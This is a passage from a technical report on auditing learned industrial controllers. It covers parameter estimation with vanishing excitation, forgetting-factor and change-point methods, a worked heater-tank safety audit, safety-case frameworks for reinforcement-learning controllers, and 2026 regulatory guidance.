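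The remaining question is when the excitation can stop. Earlier schemes reduce it as the prediction error falls, but a controller can predict ordinary operation well with a wrong model. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, tie the amplitude to the estimator's own uncertainty instead:

σ = σ₀ (p/p₀)^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here p is the largest eigenvalue of the estimate's covariance matrix, and σ₀ and p₀ are the starting values. They prove that the excitation fades to zero while the estimates converge to the true parameters. In a simulation with six unknown parameters, an input of two sine waves was not enough to identify them all. Adding noise was enough, whether its size stayed constant or faded by this formula.

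The proof covers a stable, noise-free plant whose main input does not depend on the measurements. It also assumes that the plant stays the same. Since p can never rise, the excitation never comes back, and the scheme would have little chance of detecting scale on the heater a year later. The earlier schemes keep a small minimum amplitude partly to respond to such changes.

### Neural networks and people in the loop

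Freezing a network after training makes its rule easier to audit, but the frozen network may face conditions that its training data did not cover. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) examines how a network's own commands can create such conditions. The paper's two proofs and its simulations support different claims.

The first theorem shows that a frozen network with slightly wrong weights shifts the plant's path by a limited, non-zero amount, as long as the error affects the network's commands. The second shows that a network that keeps learning converges to a local optimum if its steps are small enough. Both assume that a conventional controller keeps the plant stable throughout, and the second also assumes that the plant settles much faster than the weights change.

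Lippi simulated a joint with a spring that responds nonlinearly. A conventional controller first made small movements to collect 150 training samples. At that size, the nonlinear term was at most 0.004, about a sixth of the noise, so the network could not learn it. Lippi then asked for much larger movements. The frozen network went out of control in 64 of 100 runs. The other 36 runs gave these average errors:

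| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With the frozen network | 0.122 |
| With a network that keeps learning | 0.004 |
| Same, learning too slowly | 0.710 |
| Same, learning too fast and without a limit on step size | 19.3 |

These averages make the frozen network look better than it was, because they leave out every run in which it failed. The simulations also don't confirm the theorems. The first theorem predicts a limited shift, not a runaway, and Lippi says the second theorem's conditions are intractable to check for this system, so the simulations use a simple cap on step size instead. The 64 failures are better evidence about the effects of training on small movements than about the effects of freezing, but they are still a good reason to find out what range of conditions a frozen controller saw in training. The last two rows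 show that adaptation has risks too, since learning at the wrong speed was worse than having no network.

*On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) examines a control loop with two learners. In the experiments it discusses, a person moves a cursor with muscle signals while the decoder that translates those signals adapts to the person. Researchers had estimated the person's rule by regression over short windows when the decoder stayed fixed, and had interpreted changes in the estimate as changes in the person.

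Waggoner proves by construction that the estimates can't distinguish a fixed rule from a changing one. One imagined user follows a fixed rule, while another changes rules within each window so that the changes average out, and the regression gives the same answer for both. Similarly, a tank controller that always followed h = −1.37T would give the same slope as the one that switched between two rules. But the record contains more than the regression estimate, and on the tank the switching is immediately obvious from the errors. Such a pattern is much harder to see in a person's muscle signals because they are noisy.

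The paper has no simulation or new data, so it doesn't show how often the problem matters in practice. Waggoner proposes adding random probes to the decoder, which would serve the same purpose as the tank's test signal, but does not test the idea. An auditor could face the same situation at a plant where operators gradually change their habits as they get used to a learned controller that is also changing.

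### Forgetting old data

The standard way to follow a changing relation is recursive least squares with a forgetting factor. The analyst updates the estimate at every step and gives a sample that is n steps old a weight of λⁿ, with λ slightly below 1. The memory is then about 1/(1 − λ) samples. A short memory follows changes quickly but leaves more noise in the estimate. For the tank's heater, moved by a white signal of variance 1, the trade-off is:

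| Forgetting factor λ | Memory in samples | 95% margin on the heater's coefficient | Steps to absorb 90% of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.31 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.14 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 2,300 |

If the heater suddenly lost half its effect, the coefficient would fall by 0.25. With λ = 0.95, this change would be too small to distinguish from the noise. With λ = 0.999 it would be obvious, but at one step a minute the estimate would take more than a day and a half to make most of the adjustment. The margin in the table also excludes the error from this lag. If scale buildup lowered the coefficient by 0.0001 at every step, the slowest estimate would stay about 0.1 too high, more than twice its stated margin.

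Forgetting has a worse side effect when the data lack excitation, because the estimator keeps discarding old information without gaining any to replace it. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) calls this estimator windup. Under the tight rule, the tank's data contain no information about one combination of a and b. With λ = 0.99, the estimator's variance for that combination doubles about every 69 steps and grows 23,000-fold in 1,000 steps. A small irregularity, such as a brief limit on heater power, can then cause large errors in the estimates. If an adaptive controller uses the same estimates, its rule may change abruptly after a long quiet period.

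Several methods, including *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) and *SIFt-RLS* (2024), forget old data only where new data arrive to replace them. This keeps the variance from growing without bound, but the estimator keeps its old values for anything the new data don't cover. An auditor might then see a narrow error margin around a heater coefficient that was last correct before the scale built up.

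### Finding when the relation changed

If changes are sudden and rare, as with periodic retraining, it is better to locate them and analyse each period separately. A change-point test compares the fit before and after the date of a possible change. Changes in a noise-free control rule are easy to find. When the tank's controller switches from −1.8T to −T, for example, the ratio of heater power to temperature changes at the next step.

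Changes in the plant are harder to find because of the noise. If the heater movements are white noise with variance 1, the auditor needs about 250 samples on each side of a known date to have an 80% chance of detecting that the heater has lost half its effect. If the auditor doesn't know the date and tests 500 candidate dates with a Bonferroni correction, the number rises to about 720 on each side.

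Causal discovery methods can extend this to many variables at once. CD-NOD adds time to the list of variables. If a variable still depends on time after the analyst has accounted for its causes, its mechanism has changed. On the two-rule tank, heater power given temperature would depend on time, while the next temperature given T and h would not, so the method could correctly attribute the change to the controller. A linear test would miss the change because the average heater power is zero under both rules. The method would also fail on the ageing tank whose controller compensates perfectly, since the next temperature there doesn't depend on time, heater power or anything else in the record.

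J-PCMCI+ pools several datasets, for example from different plants or seasons, and includes variables that describe the context of each, so it suits an auditor who has version numbers for the controller. Regime-PCMCI doesn't need them because it sorts the samples into regimes itself. Newer methods also look for unrecorded regimes. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (Zan, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) alternates between dividing the series and finding a causal graph for each part, and reports better results than the methods it compared against. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) adapts the independence tests to show whether a dependence holds in every regime or only in some, and passes the results to standard algorithms.

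All the regime methods need enough data from each regime. A controller that retrains daily and acts every five minutes produces 288 samples per version. Even if the chiller controller's rule had been linear, with one coefficient for each of its 50 measurements, a model fitted to one day's data would have had about 42% higher squared error on new data than on the data used to fit it. A rule that changes a little at every step has no regimes, so it can't meet this requirement.

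Combining the regimes into one graph brings back the problem of the pooled regression. In some of their simulations, Stein and colleagues changed the causal links partway through and counted a link as real if it existed at any time. This makes sense for an auditor who doesn't want to miss a link, but a graph of the control rule that includes every link from every version might describe a controller that never ran.

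### Memory, version logs and frozen rules

Better records can avoid much of this estimation. For a controller with memory, the simplest approach is to include earlier readings in the fitted rule. An integral term depends on every past reading, so no fixed number of them captures it completely, but adding the previous output often does. If h(t) = −T(t) − 0.2 × (sum of all temperatures so far), then h(t) equals h(t−1) − 1.2 T(t) + T(t−1). The extra terms need more data, and including the previous output increases the risk that the substitute mostly copies that output. With a runnable copy, the auditor can instead set the memory to a chosen state before each test, or run the same sequence of readings twice from the same starting state. Two different responses would mean that the weights have changed or that the controller's output is partly random.

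For a controller that retrains, engineers can save every version of the weights and record when each was active. With this record, the auditor of the two-rule tank would fit −1.8 and −1 exactly, from a couple of samples each. For a network with a million weights, each version takes about 4 megabytes, so saving one a day takes about 1.5 gigabytes a year. If the weights change at every step, engineers can save the starting weights, the training data and the random seeds, then recompute any later version by rerunning the learning algorithm. The log also has to include the software that scales the readings and limits the commands, since changing that software also changes the rule.

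The analysis takes more work. Repeating the 30,600-run test of measurement pairs on every daily version for a year would take about 11 million runs. A computer may be able to do that, but people would still have to examine the differences it finds.

Freezing the weights removes the problem while the plant test lasts. It also stops the controller from learning from the test signal, which could change its rule in response to the audit. The engineers should freeze only the weights and let the controller's memory, such as an integral term, keep running, because stopping it would also change the rule. Freezing makes the statistics simpler too. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) offers some support for this by showing that least-squares estimates regain their usual bell curve when the analyst computes them separately for each batch, provided the learner still tries every option often enough.

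The 13-hour test that detects the tank's heater effect fits between two daily updates, but the week-long test that measures the effect would require freezing the controller. How long a freeze is acceptable depends on why the controller adapts. If it adapts to slow fouling, a week's freeze should do little harm. If it adapts from minute to minute to keep an unstable process under control, freezing it could be dangerous, and the engineers would need a conventional controller ready to take over.

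## What could such evidence contribute to a safety audit?

The argument that a learned controller is safe depends on claims about the plant, such as "the heater cannot make the tank overflow", and claims about the controller, such as "it cuts the heater when the level is low". Engineers usually base these claims on drawings, design documents and the vendor's tests. An auditor can check them independently using an influence map estimated from data and a recovered control rule. This evidence can't prove that a plant is safe, but it can show that a claim is wrong or that there isn't enough data to support it.

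### An audit in seven steps

1. The auditor lists every writable variable, with the range the controller may use, the interlocks that can block it and the people who can change those permissions. On the tank, the controller may raise the heater power by up to 4 units.
2. Process engineers draw up the expected influence map from the piping diagrams and the hazard analysis. They give a reason for every entry, including every zero. For each pair they believe to be unconnected, they also write down the largest effect that would be harmless.
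3. A data analyst who has not seen that map estimates another one from the historian, with a margin of error for every effect. Variables that hardly moved go on it as "untested".
4. The plant's management authorises tests of the doubtful links, starting with those where a mistake could do the most harm. If a test would be too dangerous on the plant, engineers run it in a simulator.
5. The auditor compares the two maps.
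6. The auditor examines the control rule, preferably by running a copy of the controller offline, and looks for readings that would make it write a harmful value.
7. The auditor sets the conditions for repeating the audit.

Before they see the estimates, the engineers have to decide how large an effect can be and still count as harmless. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever bound the data produce as small enough.

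Combining the map and the rule can reveal a hazard that neither reveals alone. Suppose the tank's thermometer sticks at 2.3 degrees below normal. The rule h = −1.8T then holds the heater at its maximum of 4. The steady-state gain is 5, so the tank warms by 20 degrees, past its limit of 15, even though the controller follows its rule correctly.

New weights, a retuned loop, a cleaned heat exchanger or a recalibrated sensor can each make some of the results outdated. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a safety argument stays valid only while its predictions about the system hold, and engineers must revisit the argument when those predictions fail. It therefore helps if the auditor writes some predictions in a form a computer can check. Under the tight rule, for example, a correlation between successive tank temperatures would mean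 that the heater, the tank or the rule has changed.

A full audit after every update is impractical for a controller that retrains daily. Engineers could rerun the offline tests automatically and hold back any version whose outputs differ too much from the last approved one. They would not have to repeat the plant tests each time, because retraining the controller doesn't change how the tank responds to the heater.

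### What a mismatch may mean

When the two maps disagree, either the plant differs from its documents or the analysis has gone wrong.

| Mismatch | Possible cause in the plant | Possible cause in the analysis | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected link | Undocumented pipe or wiring, leaking valve | Unrecorded common cause, control rule mistaken for a plant effect, chance | Data analyst |
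| Missing link | Stuck valve, failed heater, frozen sensor | Feedback, too little movement, too few samples | Data analyst and instrument technician |
| Wrong sign | Reversed wiring, effect that changes with load | Feedback, swapped data columns | Operations manager |
| Wrong delay | Slow valve, changed flow, partial blockage | Averaging or inaccurate recording times | Instrument technician |

An unexpected link among 50,000 pairs could easily be a false alarm, so the analyst should test it on new data before anyone inspects the equipment. If the link holds up, a process engineer looks for a physical path that could explain it, and the team responsible for the hazard analysis decides whether the controller may keep writing that variable. In the meantime, operations staff can narrow the variable's allowed range. If the link comes from a protective rule, such as one that cuts the tank's heater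 at low level, changing the controller to eliminate the link would remove the protection.

A missing link is easier to overlook. Suppose the analyst finds no effect of the heater on temperature while the tight rule is running. If the temperature has a standard deviation of about 1, the heater is probably working and feedback is hiding its effect. If it is about 2.3, the temperature is varying about as much as it would without control, and a technician should check the heater.

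A wrong sign deserves the fastest response because it could make the controller's corrections increase the error. If somebody reversed the heater's action, so that a command for more power delivered less, the tight rule would multiply every temperature deviation by 1.8 at each step. The operations manager should be ready to return the loop to conventional or manual control while a technician checks the wiring. But if the tank has held its temperature steady for months, it can't have this fault, and the analyst should suspect the estimate first.

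Even a small error in the assumed delay can matter. If the heater's effect arrives one step later than the designers assumed, the temperature's standard deviation under the tight rule is 2.6, which is higher than if the heater were left alone. With two extra steps of delay, the temperature swings grow until the heater reaches its limits. If the technician confirms the extra delay, the controller's vendor has to find out whether the training simulator included it.

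### The heater and the overflow limit

The expected map for the tank shows no effect of the heater on the level, because a heater adds no water, so the engineers left the heater out of their overflow risk analysis. But the 400 open-loop samples show only that any lasting effect is at most about 2 units of level per unit of heater power.

Whether this is good enough depends on the overflow limit. Suppose the tank overflows at 16 units above its normal level, and the engineers accept an overflow on at most one step in 100,000, whatever the controller writes to the heater. With both writable variables at zero, the level has a standard deviation of 3.2 and exceeds 16 on about one step in 3.4 million. If the controller held the heater at 4 and the effect were as large as the bound allows, the average level would rise by 8 and the tank would overflow on about one step in 160. The record contains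 no evidence that this would happen, but doesn't rule it out.

The requirement allows an average rise of only about 2.3 units, or 0.58 per unit of heater power. Lowering the bound to 0.58 would take about 4,500 open-loop samples, or three days at one step a minute. It would take somewhat more if the analyst also accounted for uncertainty in the level's own factor of 0.95.

Ordinary operation under the tight rule would be quicker because it moves the heater with a standard deviation of 1.8 instead of 1, so about 1,400 samples would give the same margin. Feedback does not hide this effect because the controller isn't using the heater to hold the level. However, heater power under this rule is a fixed multiple of temperature, so a direct effect of the heater on the level could cancel an effect of temperature, whereas a test signal would separate the two effects.

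A physics calculation is a quicker way to estimate the heater's effect on the water level. Water that warms by 20 degrees expands by roughly 1%. If one unit of level is 1% of the tank's height, running the heater at 4 would raise the level by about 1 unit at most, well below the 2.3 units that the engineers can accept. But the calculation covers only an effect that someone anticipated. It would miss a wiring fault that opens the cold valve whenever the heater power rises, which the data might reveal.

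Even the tighter bound would be weak evidence for meeting a requirement of one step in 100,000, because the upper end of a 95% interval falls below the true effect in 2.5% of cases. The engineers could combine the physical argument with the data and still keep an independent high-level shutdown. Until they have the extra data, they could also limit the heater to 1.1 units above normal, which keeps the possible rise within 2.3 units under the present bound.

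### Where the evidence fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building a safety case for a controller trained by trial and error. Its six stages cover the scope, the safety requirements, the data and test plans, training, verification and deployment.

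An estimated influence map would be useful at several of these stages. The procedure starts from a description of the system and its surroundings, which an auditor can check against the map. Imrie and colleagues also require a training simulator to replicate real dynamics, which an auditor could test by comparing the simulator's gains and delays with those of the plant. Tests of the control rule belong to verification, where an independent team writes a plan that the developers cannot see while building the controller. After deployment, AMLAS-RL calls for a log of erroneous behaviour that includes sequences of states, not just single moments, which would also help with a controller that has a memory.

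Imrie and colleagues' worked example is a simulated vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It reached the goal in 60.8% of 500 random trials and in 57.6% of 250 trials that started close to an obstacle. They conclude that the vehicle does not meet the requirement when it starts close to an obstacle. But with so few trials, the margins of error are about 4 and 6 percentage points, so neither result shows whether the true rate is above or below 60%.

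Time in unsafe zones averaged 23.5 steps in the trials near the obstacle, so at least some of those trials broke the limit of 20. The random trials averaged 15.5 steps, which doesn't show that every one stayed within the limit. An auditor of a real plant would face the same problem, since limits usually apply to the worst case and tests often report averages.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a hierarchy of 17 questions under the goals of readiness for the real world, risk management and human control. Developers must support each answer with evidence or a justification. One question is whether the system can detect unfamiliar states. A drone developer replied that they had no complete answer but assumed that some anomaly detection was already on board. For a plant,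 a record of the conditions that the influence map covers would be better evidence, because it would show which states are unfamiliar. Another question is what information is available after a failure, and saved versions of the controller's weights would help to answer it.

Hazard analysis works backwards from an accident to the control actions that could lead to it. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2025) adapts an established method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to learned controllers. STPA considers four ways for an action to be unsafe: the controller may omit it, take it in the wrong context, take it too early or late, or stop it too soon. An influence map can help quantify "too late". For example, the tank takes fourteen steps to cross its temperature limit with the heater at 4.

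Senczyszyn and colleagues then disturb the controller's surroundings and count the failures. Their drone kept its minimum distance in every baseline test, in 90% of tests with a new type of obstacle and in 55% of tests with heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised the heavy-wind figure to 95%. This gain is useful, but it came from a disturbance the team had thought to test. Analysts still have to divide the learned task into subtasks by hand. In a plant, the influence map might give them a starting point, since it groups each writable variable with the measurements it affects.

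### Safeguards that depend less on the map

Formal verification proves mathematically that a controller cannot reach an unsafe state. The proof applies to a model of the plant, so it offers no guarantee if the real heater is twice as strong as the one in the model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer) reduces this problem by starting with several candidate models. The controller takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates, and it drops a candidate when the observed behaviour contradicts it. The safety guarantee still requires at least one candidate to be accurate.

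Observing the tank may not be enough, because ordinary operation under the tight rule would never eliminate the model in which the heater does nothing. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version of their approach that prefers actions that rule out candidate models, which would serve much the same purpose as a test signal. Their approach combines system identification with proof. Identification can supply the candidate models, and the proof can then cover every state in a model, including states that no test has reached.

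A hard limit on a writable variable works whatever the controller has learned. An influence map is needed to choose the limit, but not to enforce it. For example, halving the tank's heater limit to 2 would keep the average rise to 10 degrees only if the gain is 5.

An independent shutdown system relies on the map least. A high-level trip on the tank would close the cold valve when its own sensor showed too much water, whichever variable had caused the rise. The engineers need to know only that closing the valve lowers the level soon enough, which they can test directly without knowing every effect of every writable variable.

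However, calling the trip independent is a claim about the influence map, namely that nothing the learned controller writes can affect the trip's sensor, logic or valve. A shared valve or power supply could make that claim false. An auditor can look for such links in the records, although a shutdown valve that has barely moved all year will provide little data. The shutdown system also protects only against hazards that its designers foresaw, and an auditor might use the map to find one they missed. A good influence map therefore justifies reviewing these safeguards but never removing them.

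### Guidance, standards and law in late 2026

The most directly relevant government advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote it with eight partner agencies. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary. It advises plant owners to:

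- log the inputs and outputs of AI components with their times
- give the AI an identity in the logs that differs from any ordinary user or machine
- establish safe operating limits, and thresholds for going back to control without AI
- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop

The first two would give an auditor much of the data they need. At Yokkaichi, a separate identity would distinguish values the controller wrote from those operators typed in. CISA also calls it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology. In its advice on testing and monitoring, CISA does not ask owners to estimate how the plant responds to each output. An influence map would need protection as sensitive security information, because CISA describes engineering data such as logic diagrams and schematics as highly valuable to cyber attackers.

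Industrial safety standards mostly deal with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. A learned controller that only optimises production is normally not part of such a system, which has to protect the plant if the controller fails.

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The Yokkaichi column resembles the third case because it already has alarms and interlocks. The report's published scope does not mention causal discovery or system identification. A more detailed specification is still in preparation. The comment period on a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence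 — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which is to contain examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in service on the relevant date come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The owner of an adaptive controller would need to find out whether retraining counts as such a change.

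The omnibus also clarifies that an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for performance optimisation or automation and has no bearing on safety. The tank's controller could therefore qualify even if it was installed only to save electricity, because it could overheat the tank. An influence map would be good evidence of whether a controller qualifies, although none of the omnibus's changes to the AI Act requires one. The amended Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance but does not specify a statistical method.

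Machinery is regulated separately, which would probably matter more for a compressor sold with a learned controller than for a distillation column. The omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from 20 January 2027, as the certification company Intertek notes in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. Member states may also allow tests of high-risk AI in such products in real conditions, under a plan agreed with a national authority. This could give engineers a legal framework for some of the tests an audit needs.

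### Precedents for the separate steps

The complete audit is a proposal, and neither the assurance methods nor the official guidance above includes an example of one on a deployed learned controller. Some of its steps have precedents. For example, the chiller team checked its networks against the engineers' expectations, which was a small version of comparing two influence maps. But the developers did this check themselves, and it tested their model of the plant rather than the plant itself.

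The closest precedent for combining documents with data comes from work on conventional controllers. In *Towards Automated Safety Vetting of PLC Code in Real-World Plants*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe VetPLC, a tool that works out from the program code which events can trigger which others, then uses records from the running equipment to find how long each takes. It combines the two into timed sequences of events and checks whether any breaks a safety rule. They tried VetPLC on ten scenarios from two testbeds and found faults that the developers had introduced by accident.

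A fault on a miniature car-assembly line shows why the timing needed data: a causal graph without times would have looked correct. A robot put a part on the conveyor and sent a half-second signal that it had done so. The PLC released the pallet only if that signal was still on when another device finished updating the part's electronic tag. When engineers made the robot faster, the signal ended before the update finished, so the pallet stayed where it was while more arrived behind it.

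VetPLC needs readable program code, which a neural network doesn't have, so an auditor of a learned controller would have to replace the code analysis with tests of a runnable copy of the controller. Engineers could try the whole audit safely by hiding a few faults in a plant simulator, such as an undocumented pipe, a reversed valve and an extra delay. An auditor would then have to find them using only the drawings, the simulated historian and small tests.
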